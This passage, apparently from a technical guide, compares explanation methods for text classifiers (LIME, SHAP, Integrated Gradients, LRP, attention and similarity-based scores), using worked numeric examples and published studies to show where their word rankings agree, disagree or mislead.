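Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear classifier are roughly proportional to the words' true contributions, and that for small decision trees, the words that determine the outcome get large coefficients. But they found no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

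In the review "not good", the sign of the coefficient for "good" depends on how the regression weights the four versions of the text. With equal weights, "not" gets −2.25 and "good" gets +0.25, as with Shapley values. With almost no weight on the empty version, the coefficients approach −4 and −1.5, as with leaving one out. The equal-weight model also predicts −1.125 for the full text instead of −2, because a model with one number per word cannot fit all four scores.

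Lundberg and Lee showed that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values if the weights are different. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives a text with k of its M words left the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

For a ten-word text, a version with one word missing or only one word left counts 70 times as much as a version with five words left. The full and empty texts get infinite weight, so the fitted model must match the classifier's output exactly on both.

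LIME samples distorted texts at random, so its coefficients vary somewhat between runs. Mardaoui and Garreau give a number of distorted texts that guarantees stable coefficients, and it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. This is a worst case, so fewer are often enough, but for a long text it is worth running LIME more than once and comparing the lists.

Users can also check how well the simple model imitates the classifier on distorted texts that were not used to fit the simple model. The tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer*, which follows LIME, does this with the kidney-stone message and a classifier that has no readable word weights. The simple model chose the same class as the classifier 98.6 percent of the time, with more weight given to texts closer to the original message. The tutorial then tries an artificial classifier that assigns the medicine group if the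 message contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. TextExplainer found "medication" but missed the character count. Agreement was only 79 percent, which showed that the simple model did not imitate the classifier well.

A third test was more worrying. The classifier used sequences of four or five characters, so deleting whole words could not show which parts of a word mattered. Agreement was still 92 percent, and the predicted probabilities were as close to the classifier's as in the successful case. A good fit on distorted texts is therefore less informative when the distortions are less varied.

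### Gradients

The methods so far treat the classifier as a sealed box. If its internals are available, one can calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the class score would change if each number in a token's embedding changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its rate and adds up the results for the token:

$$a_i = \sum_{d} e_{id}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{id}}$$

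Here e_id is the d-th number in the embedding of token i. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whatever the length of the text. If the score is linear in the embeddings, a_i is exactly the token's contribution compared with an all-zero embedding, which stands for an absent token. Otherwise, there is little guarantee that a_i measures the contribution, because the slope at one point doesn't show how the score reached its value there.

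*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so the only input gets no credit. The same thing happens to the two synonyms if the network adds up their evidence and caps the total at 3. When both words are present, the score is on the flat part, so both get zero credit.

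Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures the slope all the way from a baseline to the text. If x is the input and x′ the baseline, the attribution of input number i is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. Software approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the right total. The result is easy to check because the attributions must add up to the text's score minus the baseline's score. If they don't, the calculation needs more steps.

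With the capped score, Integrated Gradients raises both synonyms together from zero and reaches the cap halfway, so each gets 1.5, the same as its Shapley value. For "not good", suppose the score between the four versions follows 2g − 0.5n − 3.5gn, where g stands for "good", n stands for "not", and each runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Gradient times input then gives "not" −4 and "good" −1.5, while Integrated Gradients gives them −2.25 and +0.25. A real network might follow a different curve between the same four scores, and the gradient methods would then give different numbers.

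Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always match. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both baselines are 0 and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller all along the path from the baseline, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

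For text, they recommend a baseline in which every embedding is all zeros. No text produces this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. They used this baseline to score words in a network that sorts questions by the type of answer wanted. "How many" counted toward a numeric answer, as expected, and so did "total number", which suggested a new rule for classifying questions. "Charles" counted toward a yes-or-no answer, which was a shortcut the network had learned.

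### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it up at each step. In a layer that adds up weighted inputs, each input receives a share in proportion to what it put in. If z_ij is the amount that unit i adds to unit j, and R_j is the relevance that has reached j, then

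$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each input adds to the unit. Two inputs that add 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 8 would get 6 and 2. In practice, a tiny number is added to the denominator of each share to prevent division by zero. Apart from that correction, the total stays the same from layer to layer, so the token scores add up to the class score. LRP needs one forward pass and one backward pass, plus a rule for every kind of layer. Its implicit reference is a network in which every unit is at zero.

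Some of those rules are hard to justify. Transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, multiply calculated values together, and one version of LRP, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. You et al. apply this rule to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leaving one out gives each input 24 either way, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. Sundararajan et al. had already objected that LRP can give different explanations for two networks that always produce the same output. They argued that the explanations shouldn't differ, since training could arrive at either network.

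You and colleagues also tested an older version, CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as fixed numbers and passes no relevance through them. On BERT models that classify film reviews, CP-LRP's scores agreed more closely with those from leaving one out than AttnLRP's did, even though AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete the top-ranked words. Whether CP-LRP is preferable depends on whether leaving one out is the right standard, given that it scores both synonyms zero.

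### Attention weights

A transformer already contains numbers that look like word scores. At each attention step, the network compares a query q with a key k_t for every token t, both of them lists of numbers it has calculated, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the length of the lists. The step outputs a weighted average of a third set of lists, the values v_t. For classification, people usually read the weights that belong to a special token whose output feeds the class score. This requires no extra computation, since the network calculates the weights anyway. The method never removes a word, so it needs no placeholder for an absent one.

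Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against a class. They also leave out the tokens' values. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier with a single layer of attention, in which each token adds its attention weight times a number that depends on its value. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a number of 0.1 adds 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a number of −3 subtracts 0.6. In one review they explained, only attention ranked "popular" first. All the methods rated "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input showed it as negative.

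Ordinary attention gives one pattern for the whole text, which is the same for every class. Label attention gives each class its own query and its own pattern. InseeFrLab's tutorial *Model Explainability*, for the torchTextClassifiers software that Insee uses, recommends label attention for seeing which tokens matter for each class. Label attention takes only a forward pass, but the designer has to build it in before training. Since the weights for every class add up to 1, even a class with no support in the text gets a ranked list. A word near the top of the Billing pattern may also be evidence against Billing. Integrated Gradients can produce a list with signs for each class, but it requires a separate calculation per class.

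Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, a dispute that Lopardo and colleagues recount. Jain and Wallace proposed that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Neither condition held in their experiments on several language tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accepted the first test but replied that the second was unfair, because Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without changing the rest of the trained model. They instead trained whole models to produce different attention, and concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless.

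Later work has mostly narrowed the claim for attention. A 2022 review by Bibal and colleagues found that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task, with better results for grammar than for other uses. Other researchers found that a transformer can perform almost as well as possible with uniform attention because its other parts compensate. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that there is no good reason to assume that attention weights capture the core of a prediction, and that gradients and LIME give more insight. Their proofs cover only a single-layer model, but in deeper networks information has more ways to bypass any one set of weights. Practice has moved the same way. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with ten attribution methods for language models, none of which simply reads off attention weights.

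| Method | Access needed | Runs for n words | What stands for an absent word | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving one out | Outputs | n + 1 | Deletion or a replacement | Exact effect of each single removal |
| LIME | Outputs | 5,000 by default | Deletion of every occurrence | Sensible scores for some simple models |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs | 2^n | User's choice | Scores add up; consistency |
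| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | A sample of the 2^n | User's choice | Scores add up; the split is approximate |
| Gradient times input | Internals | 1 forward, 1 back | Zero embedding, implicitly | Exact only if the score is linear |
| Integrated Gradients | Internals | About 20 to 300, forward and back | Zero embedding, usually | Scores add up, given enough steps |
| LRP | Internals and a rule for each layer | 1 forward, 1 back | Units at zero, implicitly | Scores add up, but depend on the wiring |
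| Attention weights | Internals | 1 forward | Nothing | Weights add up to 1 |

### The smallest set of words that changes the class

All of these methods give each word its own score, which is awkward when two synonyms matter only as a pair. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, replaces the scores with a set of words from the text. Removing all of these words changes the predicted class, while removing only some of them does not.

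Suppose the review classifier calls any score below zero unfavourable. The explanation for "not good" is then the single word "not", since deleting "good" leaves the score at −0.5. If the Billing class needs a score above 1, the explanation for the synonyms is "refund" and "reimbursement" together. For the customer message about the double charge, the explanation is "refund" and "charged" together, because the classifier chooses Technical only when both are missing.

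Testing every combination would take too long, so Martens and Provost search step by step. They first delete each word separately and record it as an explanation if deleting it changes the class. They then take the combination that has moved the score furthest toward another class, try adding each remaining word to it, and repeat. They skip combinations that contain an explanation already found. For a linear classifier with two classes, the search finds the smallest possible set if it finishes, but for other classifiers it may not find the smallest set.

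They tried this on classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with adult content, using 25,706 pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. One page changed class when they removed "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" makes sense because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. With a limit of 30 words per set, the search found explanations for 84 percent of the pages that the linear classifier had flagged. The smallest sets averaged 15 words and took about 3 seconds to find. For a non-linear classifier, they averaged 11 words but took almost three minutes. Some pages had no explanation within the limit because they contained many words that indicated adult content, and almost all of them had to be removed to change the class.

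A single list of words for the whole class would not have worked as well, since even the 2,000 words with the largest weights were not enough to explain half of the flagged pages. The method also helped explain the 46 adult pages that the linear classifier had missed. For each one, it found words that had outweighed the evidence of adult content, most often "found", "blog" and "policy".

These sets also have drawbacks. A text can have dozens of them, and a reader who sees one may think it is the only one. They don't show which word in the set contributed most to the classification. They also suit a class that needs positive evidence, such as "adult", better than a default class like "everything else", which a classifier usually chooses because nothing in the text pointed to another class.

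### Class score or probability

LIME normally explains the probability of a class, while Poché and colleagues explain the class score by default because softmax makes each probability depend on the scores of all the classes. This choice can change how important a word looks. If three classes have scores of 10, 0 and 0, deleting a word that adds 4 to the first score lowers that class's probability only from 0.9999 to 0.995, so the word would look negligible if words were ranked by change in probability.

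The class score has the opposite weakness, because a word can raise every class equally and still top the list, as the earlier example of "please" showed. Explaining the difference between the two highest class scores avoids both problems. Every method in the table except attention weights can do this, since the difference is also a number that the network computes.

### From pieces to words

If a method's attributions add up to a total, summing the scores of a word's pieces preserves that total. InseeFrLab's tutorial code instead gives each character the score of its piece and averages over the characters in the word. If "croi" scores 0.8 and "ssants" scores 0.4, the sum for "croissants" is 1.2, but the code would give it 0.56, ranking it below an unsplit word that scores 0.6. Averaging moves rare and long words down the list because those are the words tokenizers usually split.

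With methods that delete words, it is better to delete all the pieces of a word together, because removing "croi" alone leaves a fragment that may never have appeared on its own in the classifier's training data. Poché and colleagues' library scores whole words by default.

### Long texts

Poché and colleagues say an explanation usually takes 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, which can be done in seconds. Long documents can take far more. Leaving out each word of a 3,000-word report in turn requires 3,001 runs, and each run is slow because the text is long.

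Beckh, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Feature Attribution in Long Text Classification of Standards*, tested two explanation methods on about 1,000 technical standards, each of which could belong to several classes. An explanation took at least 5 minutes on average to compute, so explaining every document would take more than 80 hours. The highlighted words did not overlap with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, which makes the explanations implausible, although they may still be faithful to the classifier.

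Deleting whole sentences first, and then scoring words only in the sentences that mattered, can reduce the number of deletions. For a document of 60 sentences with 25 words each, this takes about 135 deletions instead of 1,500 if three sentences stand out. But sentences can have the same problem as synonyms. If two sentences make the same point, deleting either one may change nothing, and the search would skip both.

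## Choosing between word scores that disagree

Running two of these methods on the same prediction usually gives two different lists. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into this. Most counted it as a disagreement if two methods chose different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the numbers themselves were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales.

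### How much the lists differ

To measure disagreement on text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in order, to sort news sentences into four topics. They explained its predictions for 7,600 sentences with six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. They compared the methods' word rankings in pairs, mainly on the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence.

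For most pairs, fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words had the same position in both lists. This is a strict measure. The lists "refund, charged, invoice, twice" and "please, refund, charged, invoice" share three words out of four, but no position matches. Other measures look better. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61 percent of their top 11 words, where random picks would share about 25 percent. Over all the words in a sentence, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6 and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. (Sarpong and Commey credit the study with a median correlation below 0.5, but it reports no such figure.)

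Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. The common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a newer paper behind it (33 percent), that its result matched intuition (32 percent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 percent). Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, 12 used personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them. Relying on intuition is risky because it favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

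Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on strings of 20 tokens with random labels, so neither the words nor their positions carried information about the label. They recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. An unbiased method should rank each position first about equally often. With ModernBERT and strings of periods and commas, the plain gradient's top-ranked token was mostly near the start, while Integrated Gradients' was spread more evenly across positions but was more often a period than a comma. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, the position bias was 0.66 for the plain gradient, 0.16 for Integrated Gradients and 0.07 for LIME. Overall, ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's but more bias toward particular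 tokens.

Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to detect statements of cause and effect, and both did so almost perfectly. Each text consisted of three sentences, and every set of three appeared in all six orders, so the strongest cue should have appeared equally often in each position. BERT's explanations still favored the last sentence, especially in texts with no causal statement. LIME on BERT mostly picked verbs such as "increases" and "weaken", while Integrated Gradients on ModernBERT also picked punctuation, articles and topic words such as "climate".

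In the random-label experiments, the method that differed most from the others on position was always the most biased. This is expected when the right answer is an even spread, because a method far from that answer will also be far from the methods close to it. On ordinary text, disagreement alone is not a good reason to discard a method, since the others could agree because they share a mistake, such as the same unnatural replacement for a missing word.

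Lists can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with the same predictions across 24 datasets. Models of the same type mostly got similar attributions, but models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, often did not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested ten copies of DistilBERT with random changes to the attention weights, ranking the tokens in ten sentences by attention. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.637. Rankings from retrained models would probably differ less, because the random changes were much larger than those from fine-tuning. Still, a list explains one trained model and may change when the model is retrained.

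### Five choices behind every list

Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between methods to five choices, which users rarely see.

| Choice | What it settles | Example for text |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the score is when a word is absent | Delete the word, or average over likely replacements |
| Reference | What the text is compared with | An empty text or all-zero embeddings |
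| Path | The route from the reference to the text | Integrated Gradients raises all embeddings together |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts count, and how much | LIME's random deletions and their weights |
| Conservation rule | How the score passes back through the network | LRP's rule for each kind of layer |

Sarpong and Commey give an example in which word scores change with the message used for comparison. In terms of text, suppose a classifier's score is 1 if a message contains both "credit" and "card", and 0 otherwise. Compared with an empty message, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give each word 0.5. Compared with a message that already contains "credit", Integrated Gradients gives "card" 1 and "credit" 0. Neither result is an error, because each measures the words' effect relative to a different message.

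Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients therefore reveals little, because they share almost none of them. It is more useful to compare leave-one-out scores with Shapley values, treating absent words the same way in both. If a word's two scores differ by more than sampling error, the word must interact with others, as "good" does in "not good".

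### What the scores cannot reveal

Even with all five choices stated, a score can't be used to answer every question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that are both complete and linear. "Complete" means having local accuracy, the adding-up property described earlier. "Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

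The theorem is about a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range around its current value. It makes three assumptions:

- The feature can take many values, not just two or three.
- The baseline includes values outside the range.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks generally are.

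Suppose the user wants to tell models whose output rises with the feature from models whose output falls. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity the worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. Then, however the user reads the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 on both.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, whose baseline is 0 and whose current value is 1. Completeness fixes its score at f(1) − f(0). The feature therefore scores 1 both in a model whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and in one whose output climbs from 0 to 1.5 halfway and then falls back to 1. Raising the feature a little from its current value would increase the first model's output and lower the second's. In general, one can give the feature any score by changing the model away from the current input,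 while leaving its behaviour near that input the same. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because the models in the proof can ignore all but one of them.

A word is either present or absent, so the theorem does not directly cover deletion. But the same construction works for Shapley values. In the review "not good", the word "good" had a Shapley value of +0.25, although deleting it raised the score. If a second classifier gave "good" alone +1.5 instead of +2 and was otherwise the same, the Shapley value would be 0. If a third gave it +5, the value would be +1.75. Deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the score by the same amount in all three. So a Shapley value of zero does not show that deleting the word would leave the class score unchanged, and a positive value does not show that deleting it would lower the score.

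The theorem is about what a user can be sure of in the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on the images. None of the tests used text. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but that is a different claim, since two methods could agree perfectly and both fail these tests.

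Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question and then running the model on changed inputs. This can take many runs for continuous features. In one of their examples, checking ten features for sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs. For words, a few runs are often enough. For example, checking whether a message would still go to Billing without "refund" takes two runs.

### Why transformers do not add words up

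*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to be careful with single scores. If "refund" has a weight of 2 in an additive classifier with no bias term, the text "refund" scores 2 and "refund refund" scores 4. In a transformer, each attention step outputs a weighted average, and averaging identical values gives the same result however many there are, so both texts get the same score. Leemann and colleagues prove that such a transformer, with any number of layers, cannot match an additive classifier except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

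The proof leaves out position information, which real transformers have and could in principle use to count repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to do this for all texts. They also trained ordinary transformers, with position information, on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule for ten words. The transformers' output barely changed as they repeated "perfect" more times, although simpler neural networks had learned the expected increase fairly well.

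Some word lists for a transformer can still be useful, since a list for one text need not describe the model on all texts. But a list can mislead a reader who subtracts the scores of several deleted words to predict the model's output without them.

For such predictions, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers. The value v is what the token would score alone, and the importance s determines how much weight it gets beside other tokens. For a classifier with two classes, the difference between the class scores is then approximately

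$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "refund" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, while "please" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of 0. "Refund" gets 88 percent of the weight, and "refund please" scores 2.70. Deleting "please" raises the score to 3, even though "please" has a positive value, because all the weight then goes to "refund", which has a higher value.

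When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from a text, SLALOM predicted the new score with up to 70 percent less error than the next best method. But when they turned its two numbers into a single ranking and deleted the top-ranked words first, SLALOM did no better on average than SHAP. The second number seems to help more with predicting the size of a change than with ranking words.

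SLALOM also has trouble with negation. Its output is always a weighted average of the values, so if "good" scores +2 alone and "not" scores −0.5, "not good" must score between −0.5 and +2. SLALOM therefore can't reproduce the −2 that the classifier in the earlier example gave "not good".

### Matching the method to the question

With no single best score, it is easier to start from what the user wants to know.

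| Question | Method | What stands for the absent word |
|---|---|---|
| Would the class change without this word? | Run the classifier again and compare the labels | Deletion of every occurrence |
| Would it change if the writer had used another word? | Run it again for each alternative | The actual alternative |
| Does the classifier need this word, or would any likely word do? | Leave one out, averaged over replacements | Words that fit the rest of the text |
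| Does this word favour Billing over Technical? | Leave one out, on the difference between the two class scores | Deletion |
| How should overlapping words share the credit? | Shapley values, or Kernel SHAP for longer texts | Deletion or a fixed mask, with the reference stated |
| Which words must go together to change the class? | Martens and Provost's search | Deletion of the whole set |
| How would the score change under many combinations of deletions? | SLALOM, with some predictions checked by running the classifier | Deletion |

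The last column can matter as much as the method. Deleting "refund" from "I want a refund" would probably lower the Billing score sharply, but replacing it with likely words such as "receipt" or "discount" might hardly change the score. In that case, the score would depend on having some word about money in that place, but not on "refund" in particular.

Ordinary attention cannot show which class a word favours, because it gives the same pattern for every class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports a similar problem with a partial version of LRP and with a method that combines attention across layers. Both methods ranked tokens almost identically whichever class they were meant to explain.

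If the classifier is a language model that writes out its answer, the user also has to decide which tokens can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls for stating this, along with which output the scores explain and what stays fixed. Suppose a customer's message contains "refund", and the model writes "The customer wants money back" before "Billing". If the model's own words can receive credit, they may get most of it, and the list will show little about the customer's message. Limiting credit to the message while keeping the model's sentence fixed avoids this, but misses any effect that "refund" had by causing the model to write that sentence. Including that effect requires deleting "refund" and letting the model write its whole answer again.

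### Scoring sentences instead of words

For longer texts, another option is to score whole sentences. With Shapley values, one can either add and remove sentences instead of words, or add up the word scores in each sentence. Adding up scores favours long sentences. A sentence of 20 words that score 0.1 each gets 2.0, while "Refund me please" might get only 1.2. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages instead, which would reverse the order, with 0.1 for the long sentence and 0.4 for the short one. Deleting each sentence and running the classifier again avoids the choice between adding and averaging.

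A sentence score also keeps together words that interact, such as "not good", as CALM's scores for parts of a document do. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that single-feature scores fail even on simple functions with one group of correlated features, where group scores can succeed.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared word and sentence scores on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using four transformers. Kernel SHAP randomly samples altered versions of a text, so they ran it ten times on each text. The top quarter of sentences was more stable between runs than the top quarter of tokens in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but only when they scored sentences directly. Sentence scores made by adding up token scores were often less stable than the token scores.

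They also trained each model twice from different random starting points. For BERT on film reviews, both versions had exactly the same top quarter of sentences in 53 percent of cases, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Part of that gap arises because a review has fewer sentences than tokens, which makes an exact match more likely by chance. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random picks would match about 4 percent of the time, still far below the observed 53 percent. With 200 tokens, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible. On the Wikipedia articles, the token lists were more stable than the sentence lists for all four models.

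Zafar and colleagues then asked people to label texts that had highlighted words, highlighted sentences or no highlights. On film reviews, people were right 80 percent of the time with highlighted words, 84 percent with highlighted sentences and 87 percent with no highlights, so both kinds of highlight seemed to lower accuracy. On Wikipedia articles, where the task was to spot promotional writing, the figures were 61, 65 and 62 percent. People were more accurate with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but neither difference met the study's threshold for statistical significance.

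Sentence scores are a reasonable default for long documents, where a reader can check a few sentences more easily than hundreds of words. But they are a poor way to look for shortcuts. If a classifier relies on the "pitt" in an email address, a high score for "Write to me at my pitt address about the kidney stones" would look sensible because the sentence also mentions kidney stones.

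## Ranking words and past examples by their similarity to each class

The explanations so far score words or whole sentences by their effect on a classifier's output. Explanations can also use similarity. A help desk might justify labeling a new message Billing by showing similar earlier Billing messages, or by listing the words in the new message whose embeddings are closest to Billing.

How much such a display explains depends on whether the similarities determine the class. In some classifiers they do, so the displayed numbers are part of the decision. In other systems, a neural network predicts the class and a separate program compares embeddings afterwards. A user can't tell from the display alone which kind of system produced it.

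Both designs usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the embeddings' lengths. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. The embeddings (2, 0) and (3, 0) have a cosine of 1 even though one is longer.

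### Classifiers that decide by similarity

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the embeddings of labelled texts. For a new text, it finds the k stored texts with the closest embeddings and lets them vote. Suppose k is 5 and the customer message about the crash and the double charge has these neighbours:

| Stored message | Class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The app froze and won't open | Technical | 0.91 |
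| You billed me twice this month | Billing | 0.90 |
| Please refund the second charge | Billing | 0.88 |
| I got an error after paying | Technical | 0.87 |
| My invoice has the wrong amount | Billing | 0.85 |

Billing wins by three votes to two, so relabelling any one of the Billing messages as Technical would change the answer. The table shows all five votes. Showing only the closest Billing message would hide both how close the vote was and the fact that the closest message overall is Technical.

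A class-vector classifier replaces the stored texts with one embedding per class. This class vector can be the average of the embeddings of the class's training texts, or the embedding of the class's name or description. Fast Forward Labs' *Few-Shot Text Classification* describes the version with names, which embeds the document and each label separately and assigns the document to the closest label. This version can work without labelled examples. The natural explanation is a ranked list of classes with their cosine similarities to the document.

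Ranking the words takes another step, and whether the ranking is exact depends on how the classifier combines word embeddings into a text embedding. Averaging them works well. If the class vectors c_A and c_B have length 1 and the text embedding x is the average of n word embeddings w_i, then

$$\cos(x,c_A) - \cos(x,c_B) = \frac{1}{n\|x\|}\sum_i w_i \cdot (c_A - c_B)$$

so each word has an exact contribution to the lead of class A over class B. Take a message with three words that count, "payment" (2, 0), "invoice" (3, 0) and "error" (0, 3), and let the class vectors be (1, 0) for Billing and (0, 1) for Technical. The contributions are 0.34 for "payment", 0.51 for "invoice" and −0.51 for "error", which add up to Billing's lead of 0.34. Deleting "invoice" would hand the message to Technical.

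This sum does not work for transformers, because they mix their tokens before producing a text embedding. It also fails for some simpler ways of combining words.

### A patent that compares each word with every class

*Explainable Passage Classification* (2023) is a US patent application by Boxwell, Thomas and Summers for ranking the words in a classified text. Patent Leaderboard's page *Kristen M. Summers* lists it as IBM patent 12373650, issued on 29 July 2025.

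In this method, a trained model first assigns the text to a class. A separate step then compares the embedding of each word or two-word phrase with a representation of every class, such as a reference passage. The similarity to the chosen class counts positively and the similarities to all the other classes count negatively:

$$\text{score}(w) = \cos(w, c_{\text{chosen}}) - \sum_{j \neq \text{chosen}} \cos(w, c_j)$$

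The user can also pick the class, for instance to see which words fit a class that the model rejected.

Before comparing embeddings, the application's example code doubles their length. For a set of words, it lists the smallest value in each dimension, then the largest, and joins the two lists. A single word's smallest and largest values are the same, so its embedding appears twice.

With the same three words, the smallest values are (0, 0) and the largest are (3, 3), so the passage's vector is (0, 0, 3, 3). Suppose the class vectors are (1, 0, 3, 3) for Billing and (0, 1, 2, 3) for Technical, and the classifier picks the class with the higher cosine similarity to the passage. It picks Billing, whose similarity is 0.973, compared with 0.945 for Technical. The table shows each word's score and what happens when the word is deleted.

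| Word | Cosine with Billing | Cosine with Technical | Score | After deletion: Billing / Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payment | 0.649 | 0.378 | +0.271 | 0.973 / 0.945 |
| invoice | 0.649 | 0.378 | +0.271 | 0.954 / 0.964 |
| error | 0.487 | 0.756 | −0.269 | 0.700 / 0.445 |

"Payment" and "invoice" tie for first place, but deleting "payment" changes nothing, while deleting "invoice" changes the class to Technical. The passage vector keeps only the extreme values in each dimension, and "invoice" supplies the 3 in the first dimension. Any extreme value "payment" supplies also comes from another word. The two words still get the same score because their vectors point in the same direction, and cosine similarity ignores the greater length of the "invoice" vector.

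So even when similarity decides the class, a ranking can misrepresent the decision if its measure of similarity between words differs from the classifier's measure of similarity between texts. The score for "error" does have the right sign, since deleting the word widens Billing's lead.

The score can also be misleading when there are more than two classes. A word with the same similarity s to all K classes gives no reason to prefer any of them, but its score is s − (K − 1)s, or −(K − 2)s. This is zero with two classes, but with ten classes and a similarity of 0.5 it is −4, which looks like strong evidence against the chosen class.

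Subtracting the sum of the other similarities can also put words in the wrong order. Suppose there are ten classes, and one word has a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen class and 0.5 to each of the others, while another has 0.1 and 0. The first scores −3.6 and the second +0.1, so a nearly irrelevant word ranks above one that is clearly more similar to the chosen class than to the others. Subtracting the average instead of the sum corrects the order, with scores of 0.4 and 0.1.

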